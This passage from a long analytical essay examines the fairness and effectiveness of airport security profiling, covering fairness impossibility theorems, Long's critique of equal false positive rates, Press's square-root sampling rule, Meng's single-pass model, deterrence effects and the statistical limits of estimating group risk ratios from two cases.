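If two groups have different base rates, the false positive rate, the predictive value and the share of attackers caught cannot all match unless the profile never selects an innocent person. Suppose a profile selects half the attackers in each group and has the same predictive value in both, with one check in a million finding an attacker. Officers then have to check half a million people in each group, and the false positive rates are again 5 and 0.56 per cent. Innocent members of group A are therefore nine times as likely to be checked as innocent members of group B. To close that gap while keeping the predictive values equal, the profile would have to catch nine times as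 large a share of attackers in group B as in group A, for example 45 per cent against 5 per cent.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program for scoring defendants. In the Florida data behind the controversy, the base rate of re-arrest was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because the base rates differed and the high-risk label was about equally predictive for both groups, its error rates had to differ.

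Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, people without the trait have the same average score in both groups, and people with the trait do too. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

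Let x be the average score of innocent people and y the average score of attackers, and assume both are the same in two groups with different base rates. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to x = p(1 + x − y). This equation can hold for two different values of p only if x and 1 + x − y are both zero. Innocent people then score 0 and attackers score 1, which is perfect prediction.

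Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) showed that only random selection then gives two groups both. Equal scrutiny achieved both in the table because the officers had no information about individuals within a group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites an earlier proof that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ. It extends the analysis from particular combinations to every finite checklist of fairness criteria.

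### What changes when attackers are rare

A selection rate is the average of the rate at which officers select people with the trait, weighted by the base rate p, and the rate at which they select people without it, weighted by 1 − p. The second rate is the false positive rate. Subtracting it from the selection rate leaves p times the difference between the two rates. Since that difference can't be larger than 1, the selection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most p.

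Suppose group A makes 10 million trips, one of them by an attacker. If officers checked 100,000 of those trips using a profile that always found the attacker, the selection rate would be 1 per cent and the false positive rate would be almost the same, at 0.99999 per cent.

The two measures differ more when the trait is more common. Equal scrutiny in the smuggling example gave false positive rates of 18.5 per cent in group A and 19.2 per cent in group B. Bargh and colleagues describe an invented bank with a much larger gap. The bank preselects 30 per cent of mortgage applicants from each of two age groups. A third of the older group and a tenth of the younger would repay on time. The bank selects 70 per cent of the reliable payers in each group, but it also selects 10 per cent of the unreliable payers in the older group and 26 per cent in the younger.

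A bank has to decide which measure of fairness it cares about, but for an airport looking for terrorists, requiring equal false positive rates is the same as requiring equal scrutiny.

Almost no airline passengers are terrorists, so a group's false positive rate is nearly the same as its selection rate. This makes auditing easier, because an auditor can work out selection rates from knowing whom officers checked, whereas working out false positive rates normally requires knowing who was guilty. Bargh and colleagues, who work for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, warn that studies of selection rates alone can miss unequal errors. They criticise a Dutch human rights framework for recommending equal selection rates in profiling without mentioning error rates. Their warning hardly applies to false positives in a search for terrorists, but it still applies to false negatives, because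 nobody can estimate a rate of missed attackers from one or two cases.

The rarity of attackers also makes the impossibility results less restrictive in practice. Suppose a profile based on behaviour flags 1 per cent of innocent people and half the attackers in each group. Error rates are then equal across the groups and selection rates differ by less than one in 10 million, so officers can come extremely close to satisfying both measures without choosing people at random. They have to give up equal predictive value, though, because one check in 200,000 finds an attacker in group A, against one in 1.8 million in group B.

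Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But they measured how close two base rates are by subtracting one from the other, so one in 10 million and one in 90 million count as nearly equal. If an airport gave every passenger a risk score of one in 50 million, the calibration error in each group would be less than one in 10 million. Those scores would be useless to an official dividing a million checks between the groups, who needs to know that one group's risk is nine times the other's.

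### Long's case against equal false positive rates

At airports, the demands for equal false positive rates and equal scrutiny coincide, so a good argument against the first should also count against the second. The philosopher Robert Long (2020) made several arguments against equal false positive rates in *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*.

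The main example is a teacher who marks essays from two classes. In the first class, 20 essays deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. In both classes, 80 per cent of the teacher's Bs are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly. So 10 per cent of the essays that deserved an A in the first class got a B, compared with 40 per cent in the second.

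Filbert, one of those 4 students, complains that the marking was unfair to the second class. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the first class, because the teacher would have marked the same essay in the same way. Long argues that nobody has a complaint based on the difference between the groups' rates if belonging to the other group would not have helped them.

Long's argument is convincing for essays, where Filbert's mark depended on what he wrote, but it doesn't carry over to a profile that uses group membership. Under the even split, an innocent member of group A has good reason to prefer being in group B, because their chance of a check would fall from 5 per cent to 0.56 per cent. The argument does work for a profile based only on behaviour, if suspicious behaviour is more common in one group and officers would treat the same behaviour alike in anyone.

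Long also points out that equalising false positive rates sometimes has absurd results. If a city gave money to defendants at high risk of re-arrest, it would have to set a higher bar for black defendants to equalise the rates, and fewer of them would get the money. The measure therefore can't be a general test of fairness, but it may still be right for burdens such as searches, and Binns never claimed it was right everywhere.

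A third argument concerns lotteries. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but 30 of the 150 have to stay behind. Long thinks a lottery would be fair, and a lottery equalises the share of suitable men and women who miss out. In Long's view, people who favour equal false positive rates take an idea that is appealing in this case and apply it to cases of risk, where nobody knows who is suitable.

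An airport officer screening for terrorists can be more than 99.99999 per cent sure that any given passenger in either group is innocent, so choosing whom to check feels a lot like choosing who must miss a trip when there isn't room for everyone. But missing the trip only makes room for others, while a check is meant to find someone, and the tiny remaining doubt is the only reason for doing it. How much weight to give a lottery as a way of choosing passengers therefore depends on how many detections it would lose.

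Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly. Each wrongful detention may hurt a community more when there are many, and outsiders may draw harmful conclusions about a group that officials often detain. Long thinks these harms could justify a higher threshold for the group. Binns's worry about "over-examined" groups seems similar. But under Long's approach, the size of the harm would determine how far to raise the threshold, and the increase might fall well short of what would equalize the rates.

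### Averages and borderline cases

Long's paper draws on an objection that *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) sets out at length. Error rates average over everybody a decision affects, including people far from the borderline, so they can differ between groups even when officers apply one standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A better test of whether officers are even-handed is to compare borderline cases, asking whether the least risky person they search in one group is about as risky as the least risky person they search in the other.

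Two groups can have different false positive rates even when their base rates are equal, the same standard applies to both and the scores are accurate. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2024) supplies figures for an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden. Two rooms hold 20 people each, and a perfectly accurate score gives each person's chance of being guilty. In the first room, ten people score 90 per cent and ten score 10 per cent. In the second, ten score 60 per cent and ten score 40 per cent. A court convicts everyone above 50 per cent. Each room contains ten guilty and ten innocent people, but the court convicts one innocent person in the first room and four in the second, so the false positive rates are 10 and 40 per cent.

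If airport officers checked every passenger above a certain level of risk, they would usually check different shares of different groups, so an outsider could not tell from selection rates alone whether the officers were prejudiced. Equal selection rates usually require different standards for different groups. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that the most effective rule that equalises either selection rates or false positive rates sets a separate risk threshold for each group. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculated that equalising false positive rates in the Florida data would mean replacing a single 25 per cent threshold with thresholds of 17 per cent for one group and 31 per cent for the other.

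A group's false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. If police began arresting many harmless people from a group for minor drug offences, and courts released them all before trial, the rate would fall because the group would include more innocent defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel also equalised the rates by discarding information about black defendants until the predictions were barely better than guesswork. A court using those predictions would detain fewer black defendants, but it would choose them largely by chance rather than by how dangerous they were.

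These are strong reasons not to treat unequal rates as proof of bias. They don't refute Binns, who defended equal scrutiny even when the base rates are accurate and so never relied on unequal rates as evidence of prejudice. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves say that a single threshold may be the wrong policy when resources are limited or when a decision has large effects on people other than the one it concerns. Both conditions apply to airport checks.

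### Defending equal error rates

People who would equalise error rates at the expense of calibration often say that calibration makes a score mean the same thing for each group, so it bears on what an official should believe about someone, whereas fairness is usually about what the official then does. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman takes this view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020).

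*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) mentions work by Reich and Vijaykumar that requires a calibrated score and equal error rates for the decision based on it. An airport could similarly keep a calibrated estimate of every passenger's risk and still check an equal share of each group, without officials having to pretend that the groups are equally dangerous.

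Badly designed risk scores can also be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that tries to refuse black applicants by basing its risk scores only on where people live, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still turn away nearly every black applicant. Airport officials could make a similar mistake without ill will. If they gave every member of group A a score of one in 10 million, the scores would be calibrated even if a quick look at their itineraries would clear nine-tenths of them.

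Equal error rates are not necessarily the right alternative to calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that breaking calibration is unfair in some settings but not others, so an example from one setting can't settle what fairness requires in another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also varies the measure by use. It recommends equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive there means locking up someone who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads to a second look, it suggests that equal false negative rates may be the right measure.

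Requiring a test to detect true cases equally well in every group suits medicine better than airports, even though secondary screening is also a second look. When a test misses a patient's cancer, the patient loses the chance of treatment, so patients in every group have a claim to an equally good test. Attackers have no claim to an equal chance of being caught, and a missed attacker harms other passengers, who may belong to any group and would want officers to miss as few attackers as possible in total.

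Another defence starts from the idea of caring equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King measure this by the ratio of false positives to false negatives, and treat a difference in the ratio as initial evidence of unfairness. By this measure, equal scrutiny does worse than the even split in the airport example. With equal scrutiny, officers check about 101,000 innocent people in group A for each attacker they miss there, and about 909,000 in group B. With the even split, the figures are about 526,000 and 503,000. The ratio depends on the number of innocent people checked, not their share of the group, and group B has nine times as many people. Someone who wants equal scrutiny therefore can't just appeal to errors in general, and has to explain why the *rate* of false positives should be equal.

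Di Bello and colleagues think the false positive rate matters because it is often a sign that a person's group has changed their risk of a wrongful result. They propose testing for this directly by imagining that an innocent person belonged to the other group, while remaining innocent, and asking whether their chance of a wrongful conviction would change. Moving someone to Hedden's other room doesn't change their risk, so the rooms pass the test despite unequal false positive rates. A court that treats low income as evidence of guilt fails the test if discrimination by employers lowers the incomes of a minority.

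Di Bello and colleagues defend the test only for trials. At airports, the even split would fail it because officers choose people by group. A rule about paying cash would also fail if belonging to group A causes people to pay cash, for example because banks refuse them accounts. The rule would pass if group and payment method are merely correlated. This fits the intuition behind Long's essay example, but it means the result depends on why groups book differently, which a passenger name record doesn't show.

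### Base-rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva has proposed a measure called base-rate tracking, which seems well suited to this dispute. It requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their base rates. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, explains that scores should neither exaggerate nor understate a real difference between groups.

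Stewart and colleagues proved that every calibrated score satisfies base-rate tracking, but not every score that satisfies it is calibrated. This weaker requirement is still incompatible with equal error rates unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and using ratios instead of differences doesn't change that. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies another weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

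Base-rate tracking gives very different results at airports depending on whether it uses differences or ratios. The criterion is about scores, but Eva says that most of the discussion carries over to yes-or-no predictions. Suppose that a check counts as such a prediction. If the difference in selection rates has to match the difference in base rates, group A's selection rate can be only about 9 in 100 million higher than group B's, so group A gets about one check more than the 100,000 it would get under equal scrutiny. If the ratios have to match, group A's selection rate should be nine times group B's, which is exactly the even split. Eva doesn't choose between the two versions, so the criterion can support either policy until someone gives a reason to prefer one.

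*Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) suggests replacing exact equality with a margin, such as predicted reoffending rates that differ by no more than 5 per cent between racial groups. If that means five percentage points, airport selection rates of 5 and 0.56 per cent would pass, even though one is about nine times the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses airports to question the intuition behind Eva's proposal. Everyone puts their bags through the scanner, although some people are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and most people see this as fair. The example shows that treating unequal risks equally can be fair. But because everyone is checked, there are no checks to ration, so the example is less helpful for deciding how to divide a million checks among 100 million trips.

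Lily Hu makes a deeper objection in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024). Base-rate tracking and calibration appeal to us because we think a group's rate shows what each member deserves. But everyone belongs to many groups with different rates, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose the attacker in group A is always a young man, and young men make 2 million of the group's 10 million trips. The rate is one in 2 million for the young men and zero for everyone else, so the group's overall rate of one in 10 million applies to no one in it. Hu allows that such measures may capture something about fairness to groups, but thinks this matters much less than fairness to the people in them.

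### Why leaving race out does not equalise selection

Removing race, religion and nationality from the data stops officers from using these traits directly, but it leaves proxies for them in place, so selection rates can still differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel observe that nearly every variable in common use is at least partly correlated with a protected trait, and that some of these variables, such as education in hiring, are legitimate grounds for a decision.

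Suppose that officers in the airport example know nothing about group membership and check a quarter of the passengers who bought a one-way ticket the day before departure. Each group makes 2 million such trips, so officers check half a million from each, which is 5 per cent of group A and 0.56 per cent of group B. This rule reproduces the even split exactly without using group membership.

Leaving a trait out of a rule can make the rule less fair to some of the people the omission was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. In the Florida data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a court that ignored sex would hold women to a harsher standard. Paying cash may be a useful warning sign where nearly everyone has a bank card, but mean nothing among travellers from a country where most people pay cash.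 A computer without data on where passengers come from can't adjust for this, and it will pick out many innocent people from countries where cash is normal.

Officials could also remove everything that correlates with group membership, but they would lose useful information along with the proxies. *The Pokémon Theorem* shows that if base rates differ, and officials remove every trace of the group both from the data as a whole and separately from the data on people with and without the trait, the remaining data have no predictive value. This result holds only if the removal is complete, and, as with the other results, it matters less in practice because attackers are rare. Data that almost met the requirement could still be useful at an airport, provided that a warning sign was equally common among innocent people in every group.

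Few warning signs are like that, and officials who keep the others have to correct for them. To bring both groups back to 1 per cent in the one-way ticket example, officers would check 100,000 of the 2 million matching trips in group A and 900,000 of the 2 million in group B. Two passengers with identical bookings would have a 5 per cent or a 45 per cent chance of being checked, depending on their group. Officers would therefore need to know each passenger's group and treat passengers differently because of it, which the policy was meant to prevent.

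A lottery requires no data on race or religion, but it doesn't use any of the information in the profile. Officials could also adjust the rule, for example by checking passengers with one-way tickets less often, until a sample survey of passengers showed that the rates were about equal across groups. They would not need to record a passenger's race or religion at the checkpoint, but they would still have to ask about it in the survey.

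## How far higher risk justifies more checks

Under the even split in the last section, officers checked group A nine times as often as group B because members of group A were nine times as likely to be attackers. Checking people in proportion to their risk is not the best way to find a culprit, even when the profile is accurate. Depending on what officers are trying to do, the best rule may favour the riskier group much less or much more than proportional checking does.

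### Press's square-root rule

William Press, a computer scientist and computational biologist at the University of Texas, realised that his method for finding rare snippets of DNA in huge sets of genetic data also applied to airport checks. He published the result in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009). A malfeasor is a wrongdoer, and strong profiling means checking people at least in proportion to their risk.

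Press imagined N people, exactly one of whom is the culprit. Officials know the probability p that each person is the culprit. They check one person at a time, choosing each person with probability q. Earlier checks don't affect whom they choose next, so they may check someone they have just cleared. Press wanted the values of q that would find the culprit in the fewest checks on average.

If a look falls on the culprit with probability q, officers will need 1/q looks on average, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Officials don't know who the culprit is, so they have to weight each person's 1/q by the chance p that this person is the one:

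expected looks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

If officers sample everyone equally, each q is 1/N and the sum is N. If they sample in proportion to risk, each q equals p, so every term is 1 and the sum is again N. Sampling in proportion to risk therefore gains nothing over sampling equally, even when the profile is accurate.

Slightly increasing a person's q shortens the expected search at a rate of p/q². If this rate were higher for one person than for another, moving a little probability from the second person to the first would shorten the search. The best rule therefore makes p/q² the same for everyone, so q is proportional to the square root of p. The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically* reaches the same answer in a few lines with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for optimising under a constraint.

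Suppose one of 1,000 people is the culprit, and each person in a group of 100 is nine times as likely to be the culprit as each of the other 900. Each of the 100 then has a probability of 1 in 200, and each of the 900 has a probability of 1 in 1,800. The culprit is therefore as likely to be among the 100 as among the 900.

| Rule | Share of looks at the riskier group | Average looks if the culprit is in it | Average looks if not | Overall average |
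|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 50% | 200 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Square root of risk | 25% | 400 | 1,200 | 800 |

Sampling in proportion to risk finds the culprit very quickly if they belong to the riskier group and very slowly otherwise. These effects cancel exactly, so on average it takes as many looks as sampling everyone equally. The search is slow when the culprit is outside the riskier group because officers keep rechecking the people in it. By the thousandth look, they have checked each of the 100 riskier people five times on average. Under the square-root rule, officers check each riskier person three times as often as anyone else, which reduces the average number of looks by a fifth.

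If officers checked only the riskier group, they would never find a culprit outside it, so the average number of checks needed to find a culprit would be infinite. According to the news report *Math Backs Limited Profiling in Airport Screening*, Press considered this the worst option. John Knowles, an economist who has written many papers on racial profiling, told Scientific American's *Face Value* that earlier work had tended to assume away the waste of searching the same people repeatedly.

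### One look or many

Knowing about a ninefold difference in risk saves only a fifth of the checks because officers don't keep track of whom they have cleared. If they could, they would start with the 100 riskier people and then go through the rest. They would find the culprit after about 300 checks on average, against about 500 in random order. Press describes this ordered search as the choice of an all-powerful authoritarian state, and treats airport checkpoints as memoryless because a passenger cleared today can be picked again on the next trip.

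The statistician Xiao-Li Meng thought that a later article by Press answered the wrong question. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, argued that a checkpoint's purpose is to stop an attack on the flight. An attacker carrying a bomb goes through security once and is then either dead or in custody, so officers can't count on a second look. They should therefore minimise the chance that the attacker gets past this one round of checks, however long it would take on average to find someone by repeated sampling.

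With that aim, the best rule is to rank everyone by risk and check from the top until the checks run out. If officers have 100 checks for the 1,000 people, they should use them all on the riskier group. They would then catch the culprit half the time, compared with one time in six under the square-root rule and one in ten at equal rates. In Meng's example, officers have 220 checks for 880 people at three levels of risk. The attacker escapes 75 per cent of the time under equal rates, about 34 per cent under the square-root rule, and 15 per cent if officers check the 220 riskiest people.

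The rules rank differently when the culprit flies repeatedly. Suppose the same 1,000 people fly every week, and officers make 100 checks each week without remembering earlier ones. The table gives the chance that they have checked the culprit at least once.

| Rule | After 1 week | After 10 weeks | After 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| Square root of risk | 16.7% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
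| In proportion to risk | 27.8% | 71.7% | 97.1% |
| Riskier group only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Checking only the riskier group does all its good in the first week. Equal rates overtake that policy in the seventh week and the square-root rule in the thirty-eighth. Meng proved that the best rule approaches equal rates as the number of rounds grows. In his example, the culprit's chance of having escaped under the best rule is always less than a third of the chance under equal rates, but after many rounds both chances are very small.

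For attacks on aircraft, the single pass is clearly the better model. If an attacker has already made twenty innocent trips, checks on those trips would have found nothing, so they don't count as looks. A reader made much the same objection in a 2010 comment on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*, arguing that secondary screening detects weapons, not terrorists.

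Press's model fits regular smugglers much better than one-time attackers. A courier who carries drugs on every trip gives officers a chance to find them each time, and the harm depends on how many loads get through first. With 100 checks a week, officers would catch such a courier on the tenth trip on average if they checked everyone at equal rates, and on the eighth if they used the square-root rule. Equal checks are therefore only a little worse than risk-based checks at catching regular smugglers, but much worse at catching someone who will attack once.

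The same gap appears at the airport in the last section, where the risks are much lower. The square-root rule would give one detection every 30 years, compared with one every 50 years under equal scrutiny and one every 18 years under the even split, which is the proportional rule. Using every check on group A would give one every 10 years, but it would mean checking a tenth of that group's trips and none of group B's.

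Checks that often fail also have opposite effects in the two models. Suppose a check on a member of the riskier group would find the weapon only one time in ten, while checks on everyone else always worked. Press showed that officers should then sample people in proportion to the square root of the ratio of their risk to the chance that a check would find the weapon. They would check each riskier person about nine and a half times as often as anyone else, instead of three times. In a single pass, they should not check the riskier group, because a check there would catch the culprit one time in 2,000, against one in 1,800 elsewhere.

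### Press's own conclusion

Under the square-root rule, a group thought to be ten times as risky as average would get only about three times the checks. Press thought it fair to ask whether officials should be profiling at all at that level. When Scientific American asked whether such limited profiling was worth its social cost, Press replied, "Personally, I would say that it is not."

By 2010 Press was recommending random checks for everyone. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) gives his reasons, including that random checks are easy to run, deter people and don't depend on assumptions that may be false. Badger's *Hey TSA, Racial Profiling Doesn’t Work* quotes Press as saying that strong profiling does worse than random sampling if the probabilities are wrong, and that uniform sampling avoids this risk because it needs no data.

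Suppose that, in the example of 1,000 people, the 100 whom officials believe to be nine times as risky are in fact no riskier than anyone else. Finding the culprit would then take an average of 1,640 looks under the proportional rule, 1,120 under the square-root rule and 1,000 at equal rates. If officials don't actually know such ratios, the square-root rule is plainly safer than the proportional rule.

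In a single pass through screening, wrongly profiling a group that is no riskier than average doesn't reduce the chance of detection. If one of 1,000 equally risky people is the culprit, checking any 100 of them will catch the culprit one time in ten, whichever group they come from. A profile does worse than equal rates only when the people it picks out are less risky than average. Press's mathematics therefore supports the claim that profiling fails in repeated searches with no record of who has already been checked, but not the headline claim that it fails at airports. The more serious problem for a single-pass profile is that the risks may change once people know about it.

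### When offenders respond to the searches

In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006), the law professor Bernard Harcourt accepts that profiling a group with a higher offending rate must raise detection at first, which he calls an "iron law of probabilities". The later effect depends on how much being watched changes each group's offending, which economists call its elasticity. More searches may discourage offenders in the profiled group, but fewer searches of the other group may encourage offenders there.

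Suppose group A has 1,000 travellers and group B has 4,000. When officers search a tenth of each group, 100 people in group A and 160 in group B smuggle. Officers then double group A's search rate to 20 per cent and, to stay within their 500 searches, cut group B's to 7.5 per cent. The number of smugglers in group B rises to 180. Total smuggling therefore falls only if the higher search rate deters more than 20 smugglers in group A.

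| | Equal scrutiny | Profile, weak reaction in A | Profile, strong reaction in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers in group A | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Smugglers in group B | 160 | 180 | 180 |
| Smugglers caught | 26 | 31.5 | 25.5 |
| Smugglers who get through | 234 | 238.5 | 214.5 |

With the weak reaction, officers catch more smugglers than before, but more also get through. With the strong reaction, officers catch slightly fewer, but the airport is more secure. The number of finds is therefore a poor measure of whether a profile works. *Harcourt contra divinationem*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi's review of Harcourt's later book, makes this point. Successful searches may please the police, but police exist to reduce crime. Shalizi adds that group size also matters, since a small rise in offending among a large majority can outweigh a big fall in a minority.

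Harcourt sees no reason to assume that the two groups react equally to checks. If one group offends more because of stronger religious conviction, for example, that conviction might also make its members harder to deter. This is plausible for suicide attackers, but it is a guess about motives, and Harcourt says that nobody has measured how strongly either group responds to checks.

*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008), a response to Harcourt's book, argues that profiling is always efficient if officials do it properly. This disagrees with Harcourt less than it seems to, since he objects to searching a group because its offending rate is high. Officials who wanted only to prevent crime would instead put each extra search where it would stop the most offences, by catching people or deterring them. *Targeting the Majority* (2006) distinguishes marginal offenders, the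 people an extra search would deter, from members of a group that commits more crime on average. If the marginal offenders are mostly in the group with the lower base rate, efficient officials would search that group more. This kind of theoretical defence of profiling therefore does not support profiles built on base rates alone.

*Passenger Profiling, Imperfect Screening, and Airport Security* (Persico and Todd, 2005) applies this reasoning to airports. In its model, passengers commit a crime if they expect to gain from it, and screeners search wherever they are most likely to find something. A system such as CAPPS lets screeners tell a high-crime group from a low-crime one. This reduces crime in the group they target, but total crime may rise or fall.

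Persico and Todd still conjecture that dropping CAPPS would increase crime. They note that random customs searches were about one-sixth as likely as directed ones to uncover contraband, and they doubt that deterring low-crime groups would make up for the loss. That evidence is fairly weak because it concerns how often searches find contraband, which can move in the opposite direction from crime, and because it compares random searches with every kind of directed search, not only those based on group traits.

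Persico and Todd are more confident about better detection, which reduces crime in their model whatever the groups are like. If nearly everyone in the targeted group was honest, screeners who became better at noticing signs of guilt in its members would also search the group less. Fewer members would risk a crime, so screeners would find less by searching them and would search other people instead. Persico and Todd suggest that training in cultural sensitivity could have this effect. It would be a rare way to improve security while sparing innocent members of the group.

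### When an organisation chooses whom to send

Harcourt's table of gains and losses would look different if a central organisation, rather than many individuals, decided who would offend. Harcourt sees two main ways in which profiling could backfire. A terrorist group that knows of a profile can recruit people who do not fit it, or attackers can switch to a different and possibly deadlier kind of attack.

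There is some evidence that attackers switch between kinds of attack. American airports made screening with metal detectors compulsory in 1973, and the economist William Landes estimated that this prevented between 41 and 67 hijackings of flights leaving the United States. Later studies, which Harcourt summarises, found that other attacks, such as assassinations and hostage-taking, rose after the detectors were introduced, and that the rise was proportionally larger than the fall in hijackings. But because the detectors screened every passenger, these studies don't test whether profiling leads groups to recruit people who don't fit the profile. Harcourt could find no empirical research on that question, and Boaz Ganor, an Israeli expert on terrorism, told Harcourt that he knew of none from Israel either.

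Game theory can help clarify how recruitment would affect the best policy. *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014) models an organisation that chooses which type of person to send on an attack and officers who choose which type to search. Some types are more "reliable", meaning they are more likely to carry out the attack if officers don't search them.

Suppose a terrorist organisation can send one of two types of attacker, who would succeed 75 and 50 per cent of the time if nobody searched them. Officers can search only one type at a time, and a search always stops the attack. If they always search the more reliable type, the organisation will send the other and succeed 50 per cent of the time. If they choose by tossing a coin, it will send the more reliable type and succeed 37.5 per cent of the time. The officers' best policy is to choose at random, searching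 the more reliable type 60 per cent of the time and the other type 40 per cent. The organisation then succeeds 30 per cent of the time whichever type it sends.

In this example, equal scrutiny does better than a rigid profile but worse than a mild, unpredictable one. Kydd reached a similar conclusion in an earlier paper. Good Authority's *Games Terrorists Play* summarises it as finding that some profiling that looks unfair is likely when both sides act rationally.

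The paradox in the title is that officers search most the type of person the organisation sends least. In the example, the organisation does best to send the more reliable type only 40 per cent of the time, because officers would search no one else if it sent them more often. A search of that type would therefore find an attacker less often than a search of the other. This would look like prejudice to an outsider, and Persico and Todd propose a test that treats a lower rate of finds in one group as a sign of bias. Their test assumes that officers want to make as many finds as possible. The officers in Holt and colleagues' example want to prevent successful attacks, and stopping a more reliable attacker prevents more of them.

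Holt and colleagues also had paid volunteers play the game in a laboratory. The volunteers broadly followed the predicted pattern, but those playing officers searched the more reliable types even more often than they should have. If real officers have the same tendency, a limit on profiling could improve security as well as fairness. Cotton and Li (2015) reach a compatible result by theory alone in *Profiling, Screening, and Criminal Recruitment*. When a criminal organisation chooses its recruits, the most effective policy moderately restricts officers' ability to profile. Requiring equal treatment never makes screening more effective in this case, though it sometimes can in models where offenders decide for themselves.

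These models probably overstate how quickly an organisation can adapt. Finding a willing recruit takes time, and Persico and Todd allow for this by making it costly for passengers to delegate a crime to someone in another group. If the cost is high enough, nobody delegates. Harcourt raises the possibility that a terrorist organisation is already recruiting outside the profile for its own reasons. In that case profiling would barely change its behaviour, but the profile would also be less accurate from the start.

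### The case for random checks

Random checks make it harder for an organisation to avoid checks by choosing whom to send, an advantage that a calculation of average detections leaves out. If officers choose 100 of 1,000 passengers by lottery, every passenger has a one in ten chance of a check. Any unequal division of the 100 checks leaves somebody with a lower chance. The proportional rule raises the average chance of catching the culprit from 10 to 28 per cent, but only 5.6 per cent of the people outside the riskier group get a check. An organisation that could recruit anyone, and whose recruits were all equally capable, could send whoever was least likely to be checked, and the lottery makes that person's chance of a check as high as possible.

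This guarantee protects against wrong estimates of risk, so its value depends on how far officials trust those estimates. If they are sure that the ratio is nine to one and will stay there, they give up many detections to get it. If they suspect that attackers will adapt, or that the ratio comes from a handful of past cases, the guarantee is worth much more.

The guarantee comes from the lottery. Equal group rates don't provide it, because officers can still profile within each group. Random selection doesn't require equal group rates either. The officers in Holt and colleagues' game choose at random but favour one type by 60 to 40, and CAPPS combined scores with a random draw.

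Random checks also let officials estimate how often members of each group offend. In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt defines a group's "natural offending rate" as its rate when police sample at random, and notes that nobody can measure it under any other conditions. Without this baseline, officials can easily mislead themselves. Press gives the example of police who think that people called Patrick are more likely to drink and drive. If they breathalyse more Patricks, they will almost certainly find more drunk ones, and if they take this as proof, they will test even more of them. A random sample would let them compare how often Patricks and other drivers are found drunk.

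How much a lottery deters attackers depends on the share of passengers it selects. At the airport in the last section, each attacker has a 1 per cent chance of secondary screening, which is unlikely to deter someone willing to die. Better ordinary screening might do more. Persico and Todd cite a 2002 news report that screeners missed 24 per cent of weapons in baggage. If that were still the rate, a perfect secondary check on 1 per cent of passengers would reduce it to 23.76 per cent. Lowering the ordinary check's miss rate to 23 per cent would achieve about four times as much, without officials having to decide which passengers to single out.

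## Whether group base rates are known and profiles work

The calculations in the last two sections mostly assumed that officials knew how much riskier one group was than another. In the airport example, group A was nine times as risky as group B. If officials had only that year's record, their evidence for that ratio would be two attackers, one from each group.

### What two attackers can tell an analyst

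An analyst can work out which other ratios would fit the same record. If the true ratio is R, each of the two attackers has a chance of R/(R + 9) of coming from group A, because group A makes a tenth of the trips. That chance is one in ten if the groups are equally risky and one in two if group A is nine times as risky.

An exact 95 per cent confidence interval excludes any ratio that would make the actual result, or one further in the same direction, less than 2.5 per cent likely. If π is the chance that an attacker comes from group A, then at the lower end of the interval the chance that at least one of the two attackers comes from group A is 2.5 per cent. So 1 − (1 − π)² = 0.025, which gives π = 0.0126 and R = 0.11. At the upper end, the chance that at least one comes from group B is 2.5 per cent, so 1 − π² = 0.025, which gives π = 0.987 and R = 706.

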